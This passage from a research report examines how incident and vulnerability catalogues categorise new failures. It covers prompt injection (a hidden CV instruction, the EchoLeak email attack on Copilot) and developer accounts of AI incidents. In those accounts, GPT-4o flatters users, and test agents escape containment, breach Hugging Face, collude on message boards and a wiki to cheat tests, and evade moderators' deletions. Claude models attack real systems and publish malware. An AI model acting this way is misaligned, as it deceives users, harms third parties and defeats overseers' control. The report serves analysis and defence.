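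This type of misclassification concerns how serious an event was. Lalani and colleagues did not test whether the misfiled deaths included new kinds of failure. A new kind of failure among them could get less attention, because the database held 11.8 million reports by the time of the dispute and reviewers have to choose which to read first. The researchers could find the misfiled deaths only because MAUDE keeps the written descriptions alongside the codes.

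MAUDE produces useful warnings. Device reports were the source of almost half of the FDA's safety communications about devices from 2011 to 2019, according to MedTech Dive. But many reports arrive too late to help. BMJ Group describes an analysis that found more than 400,000 reports were submitted more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

### AI devices and the code for "malfunction"

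Within this evidence, reports on AI-enabled medical devices are the most closely related to AI incidents. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on such devices from 2010 to 2023. Reporters had classified 91% of them as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

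The headings often misstated what had happened. Both reports in the death category involved glucose monitor users whose deaths had no apparent connection to the device, while MAUDE listed other deaths under milder headings. One report classified as an injury described a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Some "malfunctions" of the glucose monitor were also user errors, including one with an expired test strip.

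The reports also lacked important details. None included the event's location, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Location matters for AI because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients.

Some AI failures do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but nobody could call one healthy patient's result a malfunction, since an 80% chance of disease implies a 20% chance of being well. MAUDE also has no way to record that a device has become less accurate as its patients changed, or that it works worse for one ethnic group. A new code would not solve this, because the form is designed for reporting an event and the failure is a pattern across many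 patients.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to how hospitals use a device. Regulators would then know when a device might have started to behave differently, even if nobody had noticed any harm.

The reports are also hard to find. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that the main naming systems for devices have no terms for AI. To locate relevant records, they looked up the product codes of AI devices they already knew and screened other devices with similar codes. They also tried language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough. A search that starts from known devices is likely to miss unfamiliar ones.

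In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer some support for reading the reports that end up in residual categories. They linked 903 AI devices to MAUDE reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries, and sorted the problems into 27 broad categories. One covers all software, whether or not it uses AI. Another, "insufficient information", is a residual category for reports too vague to classify. Manufacturers had recalled nine of the 18 devices with a problem in that category, compared with 43 of the 903 devices overall.

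After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that a problem in this category roughly tripled the rate of recall. The plausible range ran from a slight decrease to almost 13 times the rate. They appear to have counted problems regardless of when they were reported, so some reports may have come after the recall. This is weak evidence that vague reports predict trouble, but a reason not to discard them.

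The same data give a warning about silence. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Splitting reports into small groups can also hide AI harms, although here the split is by product rather than by type of harm. The incidents in which Replit's agent, Google's Gemini CLI and the agent in Cursor destroyed users' files or databases involved three products. An analyst who counted by product would find one such incident for each, and would reach three only by counting all coding agents together. Balocco and colleagues similarly recommend comparing each new medicine with others whose names share an ending, such as "-statin", because they usually work in the same way. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin stood out in such a comparison, with 3.16 fatal cases of muscle breakdown per million prescriptions against 0.19 for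 other statins. They admit that the method cannot help with the first drug of a new class, and it would also fail for the first AI product of a new type.

Harm labels for AI are often too broad. The MIT subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" covers about 26% of the labelled incidents on AIID's site. Even if every incident involving some product had this label, the product's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would be only about 3.9. The product would need the label on more than half of its incidents to reach a PRR of 2. Disproportionality analysis would work better with codes for specific events, such as "agent deleted data", and a separate list of which codes to group.

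The greatest obstacle is that AI products change while keeping the same name. A tablet of practolol contained the same drug in 1974 as in 1970, so doctors' reports from different years could be added together. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Commercial chatbots and coding agents probably change more often than regulated devices. If a database records only the product's name, reports of a failure that began with last week's update will be mixed with years of reports on earlier versions.

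Exposure is also harder to code for AI incidents than for medicines. A yellow card lists the drug the patient took. An AI agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a customer's instructions and permissions, and any of these could have caused the failure. An incident database would need separate fields for the model, its version, the software around it and what the system had permission to do. Many of those fields would be empty, because news reports seldom include all of these details.

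Drug reports also omit the number of people who took a drug without harm. The PRR partly avoids this problem by using the drug's other reports as a substitute for the number of its users. This works less well with news stories, because journalists choose what to cover. If they find chatbots and suicide more newsworthy than chatbots and bad tax advice, suicide will make up a large share of recorded chatbot incidents whatever the true rates are.

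Counts of use can reveal harms that reports miss. Balocco and colleagues cite a study of health records which found that researchers could have detected the heart attack risk of the painkiller rofecoxib 3.5 years before its withdrawal. AI developers that log how customers use their products can measure use even more directly. They could calculate how often each version of an agent deletes data per million sessions, and see the rate change within days of an update. Nobody can calculate that rate from AIID or the other public databases, because they record only incidents and not total use.

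## How long does a new kind of failure wait for a category? Evidence from security catalogues and AI harm lists

Category delay is the time from the first public report of a kind of failure until a catalogue has a category for it. Computer security is a good field for measuring this delay because the main catalogues publish dated histories of their entries. Security specialists also keep separate lists of individual flaws and types of flaw, so they can record a flaw before they agree on its type.

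### A number before a type

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the list of individual flaws. Each flaw has its own number, so people know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, many of them software companies, assign the numbers and publish the records.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation that cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should assign it a number anyway, so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such an issue develops, the programme must consider updating its rules. Organisations cannot refuse to number a flaw solely because it involves AI, and they should assign a number even if no fix exists.

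The types come from a separate list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. A CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw, and should use a CWE type to do so. Until August 2026, the rules made no exception for a flaw whose type nobody could determine. They now allow an organisation to publish the record without a type, as long as it adds one when it has enough information.

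If someone later corrects a flaw's type, its number stays the same, so earlier warnings and repair notes still refer to the right flaw. Kumar and colleagues copied this arrangement for their registry of AI agent incidents. AIID similarly gives each incident a number before anyone applies a taxonomy.

Under CVE's rules, two flaws should also get different numbers if developers could fix one without fixing the other. The same test could help with AI incidents. For example, the Replit agent's deletion and its false statements would count as two failures.

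CVE covers only weaknesses that someone could exploit, so an agent deleting a database on its own would probably not qualify unless an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

### Types at several levels of generality

CWE contains more than 900 types at four levels, called pillar, class, base and variant. The table shows where prompt injection belongs. "Neutralization" here means making outside input harmless before passing it to another part of a system.

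| Level | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper neutralization (CWE-707) | Any failure to make input or output safe |
| Class | Injection (CWE-74) | Outside input that changes how another component interprets what it receives |
| Class | Command injection (CWE-77) | Outside input that changes a command |
| Base | Prompt injection (CWE-1427) | Outside input that a language model confuses with its developer's instructions |

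MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* recommends mapping a vulnerability to the two most specific levels, base and variant, whenever possible. If nothing at those levels is accurate, a class may be acceptable. Someone who still finds no suitable type may have discovered a gap in CWE, and MITRE invites them to propose a new entry.

The broad levels are useful for a new kind of failure because they allow a label that is vague but still true. A vague label gives less help with the remedy, because someone who knows only that a flaw involves "injection" knows roughly what went wrong but has little idea what to change.

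### Prompt injection waited 26 months

Prompt injection happens when a language model treats text it was given to process as an instruction. For example, if an employer uses a model to judge job applications, an applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The applicant's trick is an indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that InjecAgent tests for.

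The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in a blog post on September 12, 2022. According to David C, who also links to an account by the security company Preamble, people initially reported it as command execution. The first public report may therefore be older than the name. If so, the true delays are longer than those in the table.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, included prompt injection in its top ten for language model applications. MITRE's *CWE-1427* cites a version of that entry from October 2023, so OWASP had a category by then. The other dates come from the same MITRE page, a public listing of flaws of this type, also titled *CWE-1427*, and the record of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

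| Event | Date | Months after naming |
|---|---|---|
| Willison names prompt injection | September 12, 2022 | 0 |
| OWASP has an entry (latest possible date) | October 16, 2023 | 13 |
| Someone proposes a CWE type | June 21, 2024 | 21 |
| MITRE publishes the type | November 19, 2024 | 26 |
| First listed CVE record with the type | February 13, 2025 | 29 |
| Microsoft publishes EchoLeak under another type | June 11, 2025 | 33 |

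Most of the 26 months passed before Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the proposal that became the entry. MITRE then took five months, about a fifth of the delay, to collect comments from an AI working group and publish the entry. The rest of the delay was probably because nobody was responsible for noticing the gap. Others may have proposed a similar type earlier without success, but the entry's history does not include rejected proposals.

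Few people used the new type at first. In GCVE's listing *CWE-1427*, the next record after the February 2025 one, which concerned the software development platform GitLab, appeared eight months later. The listing contains only 19 flaws, the newest recorded in August 2026. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 285 events from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations. Many of these events do not involve prompt injection or have no CVE number, but the difference suggests that many prompt injection flaws have another type or none.

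At least one flaw seems to have been filed under prompt injection by mistake. In November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427* listed a flaw in building-control software that lets an attacker substitute a malicious file for a legitimate one. The flaw has nothing to do with language models. CWE's number for that type of flaw is 427, so someone may have typed an extra digit.

### What the word "injection" suggests

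Prompt injection most resembles an older flaw, SQL injection, in which a website builds a database query from text a visitor typed and the visitor includes a command in that text. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the developer's command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

David C argues that this comparison is dangerous because language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is even less reliable, since an attacker can always reword an instruction.

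He recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, a system that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers would not be allowed to use. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task. David C reports that many colleagues with experience in web security misunderstand this. That is one expert's impression and not a survey, but he is directly describing people who apply an old category's remedy to a new problem.

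David C thinks prompt injection is closer to another existing category, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker tricks a program into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. CWE already lists this as number 441. Treating prompt injection this way would lead developers to restrict privileges, which is a much better response than filtering text. However, developers can fully fix an ordinary confused deputy, and he doubts that they can do the same for a language model.

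Prompt injection therefore looked like a new kind of failure to someone who started from SQL injection, but perhaps only a new combination to someone who started from the confused deputy. The existing list contained useful advice, but people looked in a different part of the list because of the problem's name.

The new CWE entry did not fully correct this. The first measure it recommends, and rates as highly effective, is to remove misleading or dangerous characters from users' input. That is the usual remedy for injection, and it conflicts with David C's view that attackers can use ordinary language. The entry also recommends treating users' input as untrusted, monitoring the model's output from outside and keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, all of which fit his advice better.

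Indirect prompt injection may still lack a category. MITRE says in its notes to a January 2026 version of the entry that a different type might be needed when a system builds prompts from third-party material it should not have trusted. The entry's references list a paper on indirect prompt injection that was available by May 2023.

### EchoLeak and its two labels

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Microsoft published the CVE record on June 11, 2025, almost seven months after CWE added a type for prompt injection, but classified the flaw as command injection. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still shows that classification.

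On February 20, 2026, the type changed to the broader "injection", according to the change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). This moved the label further from prompt injection, which is directly below command injection. MITRE discourages using "injection" for real flaws, and according to guidance in GCVE's *CWE-74*, it is often misused when a more specific type would fit.

If the prompt injection type does not clearly cover indirect attacks, Microsoft may have switched to a broader label because it was at least accurate. The record's one-sentence description calls the flaw "Ai command injection", which is more informative than either type. Someone who read the description would know that the flaw involved AI, but a researcher who counted records by type would not.

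The label pointed to the wrong fix. MITRE's *CWE-74* recommends filtering input with lists of allowed and blocked inputs, which is close to the approach David C warns about. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft offered customers controls that stop Copilot from processing external emails or reading emails marked as sensitive. These controls reduce what an attacker can reach, but they also make Copilot less useful.

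The wrong label probably did little harm. Microsoft runs Copilot as an online service and fixed the flaw itself, so customers did not have to do anything. Its engineers also knew far more about the flaw than they could have learned from the label. The label would have been more likely to mislead a developer of a similar product who looked up EchoLeak to learn from it.

We can't tell from the dates how long Microsoft took to respond. GCVE's (2025) copy of the record shows that Microsoft had reserved the number by April 9, two months before publication. But companies can reserve numbers that they never use, so the reservation does not prove that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw by then.

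### Blank and doubtful types in the national database

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details such as severity ratings and flaw types to CVE records. NIST began classifying flaws in 2007 with 19 CWE entries, 13 of them specific weaknesses and six broader categories, according to MITRE. It kept that list until 2016. By 2024 the list had about 130 entries, still a small part of CWE.

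The NVD has two residual labels for flaws that fit none of these. "Other" means NIST's list has no suitable type, and "insufficient information" means the report is too vague to classify. Neither label is strong evidence of a new kind of failure. A flaw can be "other" for NIST even if the full CWE has an exact match. For example, MITRE's prompt injection page from January 2026 does not show that type as part of NIST's list, so a NIST analyst using only that list would have had to choose a broader type or "other".

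Entries with no type are a larger problem. Securin, a security company, found in an undated analysis that 16% of all NVD entries had no CWE type. It counted 23,970 such entries since 2017, including 53 for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts*, the two residual labels became much less common in recent years, but the number of entries with no type rose sharply in 2024. Missing types make new kinds of failure harder to find, because a blank field may mean that nobody looked for a type, whereas an "other" label means that an analyst looked and didn't find one.

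Wrongly assigned types are harder to count than missing ones. MITRE acknowledges in its guidance that the industry does not identify root causes accurately on a large scale. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 01/11/2024* (2024) compares the types supplied by one security company with NIST's own choices, and 12 of 14 matched. But one of those 12 matches paired two different types, probably because NIST's shorter list did not include the company's choice. NIST attributed one of the two disagreements to the availability of a more specific type. Fourteen flaws from one company are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole database.

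A larger review, the CNA Scorecard, covered more than 23,000 CVE records from February to August 2025. The organisations that issue CVE numbers scored 89.8% for root cause information, according to Socket. This score measures whether they supplied a type, so EchoLeak's record would have passed with either label.

### The surge of 2026

The number of CVE records submitted to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than ever before, but could not keep up, and on April 15, 2026, it stopped trying to analyse every flaw (NIST, 2026).

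According to SecurityWeek (2026), NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws: those that attackers are known to be exploiting, those in software that federal agencies use, and those in software that the government has designated as critical. It still lists other flaws but marks them as lowest priority. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a flaw.

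Poleg shows that the NVD gave its own severity rating to more than 90% of CVE records published in early 2024, but only about an eighth by mid-2026. Part of that fall is deliberate, because NIST no longer routinely repeats a rating that someone else has supplied. The figures cover severity, so they do not directly measure how many types NIST checks.

These priorities are sensible for known dangers but could work badly for new ones. The first example of a new kind of failure may be a flaw that a researcher demonstrates in a little-used AI product. If no attacker has exploited the flaw and no federal agency uses the product, NIST will probably not examine the flaw unless someone asks. It will still have a CVE number and a written description, so a later researcher can find it. If NIST had insisted on classifying every flaw before listing it, the same surge would have kept many flaws out of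 the database.

### Psychological harm from chatbots

Harm categories can arrive late too. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. He based this hypothesis on how chatbots behave and how delusions develop, not on confirmed cases.

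The ten harm categories that the MIT AI Incident Tracker took from CSET did not include psychological harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later added it, along with epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Its page gives no date for the additions, but Mylius described the tracker's classification tool in 2025, so the delay after the Belgian report was less than four years and probably at least a year and a half.

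The answer also depends on the list. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a separate public catalogue with a category called "psychological safety". When they reviewed the site, they found only ten reports of concrete incidents, five of them from 2022. A suitable category is of little use if hardly anyone submits cases.

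Without a psychological category, a reviewer could still have recorded the Belgian man's death as physical harm. That label shows how serious the case was but not how the harm happened. A developer who saw only "physical harm" might concentrate on blocking dangerous instructions, whereas "psychological harm" is more likely to lead the developer to examine long conversations in which no single reply breaks a rule. The case of a person who developed delusions but suffered no injury would have been easier to overlook, because a reviewer would have had to file it under a broad heading for intangible harm.

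Even with the new category, the tracker misses harm that accumulates gradually over many events, because it scores each incident separately, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes. If chatbots made millions of people slightly lonelier, there might be no single incident to classify. Babic and colleagues identified the same problem with medical devices whose errors are visible only across a group of patients.

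Adding a category can also make the earlier delay hard to see. The tracker's language model rates incidents on all 13 types of harm, so its maintainers can apply a new category to old records. This helps researchers who study trends, but someone who looks up a 2023 incident may now find a psychological harm rating that was not available to anyone responding at the time.

### Is delay the price of stable categories?

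One argument for slow catalogues is that people need categories to stay the same. If the types change every few months, nobody can tell whether injection flaws are becoming more common or the people classifying them have started using a different label. MITRE lists this kind of trend analysis among the main benefits of accurate types. An early category can also be wrong. If MITRE had written an entry in autumn 2022, it might have described only users who type malicious instructions themselves, and developers might have paid less attention to instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

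This is a good argument for careful review, but it does not justify most of the delay for prompt injection, since MITRE spent only five of the 26 months on review. Even after the delay, the published entry's definition is still unclear about indirect attacks.

The argument is weaker still because a flaw's number is separate from its type. A catalogue can publish a provisional type quickly and revise it later without losing track of the flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Researchers who need a stable series can use the broader levels, which change less often. For example, a flaw reclassified from "command injection" to "prompt injection" would still count as injection. NIST and MITRE have also made changing a list less disruptive. When they revised the NVD's types, MITRE reanalysed some recent flaws so that their labels matched the new list, according to NIST's *NVD CWE Slice Update*.

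Catalogues can also add categories at different speeds. OWASP had an entry for prompt injection at least 13 months before CWE did. OWASP's short list of major risks is easier to update than CWE's hierarchy of more than 900 types, and an error in it does less damage to long-term statistics.

### Did anyone act sooner because a category arrived?

There is little sign that the CWE entry changed what people did. More than a year after the entry appeared, David C still saw experienced security staff misunderstand prompt injection. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, has a page for the type called *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A September 2026 copy of that page linked no defensive technique to the type, although the page is experimental. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without using the category.

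Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that depended on SQL had protected themselves. He attributes the later improvement to better default settings and methods, which developers adopted after a decade of breaches, although security specialists had a name for the problem throughout that decade.

This evidence doesn't prove that categories are useless, because nobody can observe how developers would have behaved without them. Some may have read the OWASP or CWE entry and changed a design without leaving a public record. The name "prompt injection" probably helped more than any catalogue entry, since it gave people a term to search for from September 2022. But the name also suggested a misleading comparison with SQL injection, which David C was still trying to correct three years later.

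## How did AI developers classify new failures as they happened?

The company that built an AI system is often the first to label a new failure, before any public catalogue records it. Companies rarely publish how they chose the label, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic have published dated accounts of three cases from 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can use these accounts to compare what staff called each warning, who made the decision and what they did next. The companies wrote most of this evidence themselves, after they knew the outcomes.

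### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its staff could tell from early use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

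OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experts talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and a small group of users tried it. Separate safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress.

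OpenAI was familiar with sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it, and it was not among the problems that could stop a release. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discourages it. Some OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results and a trial in which users seemed to like the model, and it went ahead with the release. The review attributes the decision only to "we", so it is unclear who made it.

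The label probably affected how OpenAI read the trial. Asking users which version they prefer makes sense if the problem is tone and style, but their approval is much weaker evidence if the problem is sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery.

Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the expert testers. That is fair in hindsight, but the review gives no figures on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year. If testers had felt that something was off about most of them, their remarks about this one would have been a weak reason to delay it. Either way, the remarks were a good reason to ask the testers for examples and write a quick test based on them.

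OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Within days, a fuller review added that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem together. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The combination of causes may therefore have been new, even though the resulting behaviour was familiar.

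Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. The second change is more useful against new kinds of failure, because a sycophancy test detects only sycophancy.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to complete their test, partly by finding the answers elsewhere. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together.

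The breach began on July 11. The table shows how OpenAI handled the main warnings before and after it.

| Date | Warning | How staff treated it | Who handled it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | Unclear | An internal team | Leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board |
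| June 27 | Alert about unusual network activity | Part of a hacking evaluation | On-call responders | The evaluation continued |
| July 5 | Alert after an internal service failed | A security compromise | Incident responders | They repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asked whether the intrusion had affected its data |
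| July 19–20 | Alert about unusual account activity | Unexpected model behaviour | Incident responders | They stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents were supposed to work separately. On May 12, one left a note on a shared internal service asking others for a missing file, and more agents began to use the service as a message board. OpenAI's report describes what the internal team saw in late May, but not what the team called this or whom they told.

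The June 27 decision is the most puzzling. Responders correctly traced the alert to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Signs of hacking may have seemed normal to them during a test of hacking. If so, the label "evaluation" had much the same effect as "in-family" did at NASA, where staff treated a problem with a familiar source as one they understood.

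On July 4 the agents overloaded the internal service, and it failed. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they had found. On July 6 OpenAI reported a flaw to the service's developer. These were sensible responses to a security compromise, but they did not remove the agents' tendency to cooperate without permission. By July 8, a day after evaluations resumed, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

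OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not complete a task were asking each other for help. If investigators had asked why the agents were exchanging messages, they might have responded to the behaviour itself, by removing the apparently impossible tasks or keeping the models out of further tests until they understood it.

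News reports based on an OpenAI presentation in early August made the July 5 response sound better informed than OpenAI's later accounts did. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that rebuilding the service had cleared the message board only as a side effect. The technical report adds that the significance of the messages was "not apparent" to the leaders of the response. These later accounts are probably closer to what happened because they are more detailed and less flattering to OpenAI.

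Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, according to The Decoder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer that might have been a victim. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's responders back to the same evaluation, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face access credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI system. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

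How long the delay lasted depends on which warning counts as the first. The Decoder, summarising reporting by Reuters, put it at a week or more. OpenAI took 23 days to make the connection counting from the June 27 alert, or about eight weeks counting from the late-May observation.

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within" traditional categories of safety or security incidents. The timeline supports this, because security staff could recognise a compromised service, but the event was also a problem with the models' behaviour, which was a matter for different specialists. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part when a model's behaviour causes an incident.

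### The wiki that OpenAI did not disclose

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, besides the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission. It reports that the agents spent about two months using a little-visited programming wiki to share advice on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others how to get around the deletions.

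OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters reported it. The company considered it misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. That description is accurate, but it does not explain why OpenAI had not disclosed the incident earlier. Whether or not the law required disclosure, outsiders learned from researchers and journalists, rather than from OpenAI, that agents had also organised themselves on a public website.

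It is unclear when OpenAI found out. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had intervened. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and said it was "past time" to define one. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

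### How OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to its own incidents

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach by reviewing its own hacking evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the review on July 23, two days after the disclosure, to look for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, when it found the first suspicious transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). By July 24, from 141,006 test runs, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

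The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed at least one for about three months. The two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed either. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and it found the incidents within two days of starting to look. This strongly supports McGregor's view that knowing about past failures helps people recognise later ones sooner.

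The precedent was useful even though it was not an exact match. OpenAI's agents had defeated their containment controls, whereas in Anthropic's tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for the outcome the two cases shared. It would probably have missed them if it had searched only for a model defeating its containment.

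Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found the missing batch and a fourth incident in it. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, including several weeks after Anthropic began looking for this kind of event.

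Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from model training and from tests unrelated to hacking. According to its later assessment, Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

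This is reassuring about similar incidents, but finding the same four again is not a strong test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The first stage would also discard any failure that left no sign of internet access, so the search would probably have missed a model that quietly sabotaged its work inside a sealed test.

A fifth case shows how the description used in a search can limit what it finds. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's July search was for access that should not have existed, so it could have missed a similar case in the company's own records.

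### From testing error to model behaviour

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the company thought Claude had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. If that explanation is right, the remedies are to check internet connections, supervise outside testers more closely and tell models which systems they may attack.

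In its later assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models. It concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it called "biased reasoning", and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Most of the evidence for this comes from the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that real organisations then installed.

Researchers took the responses Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed each one separately to new copies of the model. The copies classified 79% as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The model was much less likely to recognise the evidence as real in the middle of its task than when shown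 it separately.

The researchers then edited the transcript and let the model continue from that point. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit that it might be causing harm, but did not clearly change what it did. When the researchers added a clear statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

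In another test, Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because of the momentum of its earlier actions. These experiments cannot fully reproduce the original conditions, and Anthropic relied on other language models to grade many of the results.

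One of the July report's more hopeful points also became weaker. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Anthropic had presented this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. When researchers reran the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

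Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It was able to correct its label within weeks because it had kept the full transcripts to recheck, rather than just a one-line record of "misconfigured test".

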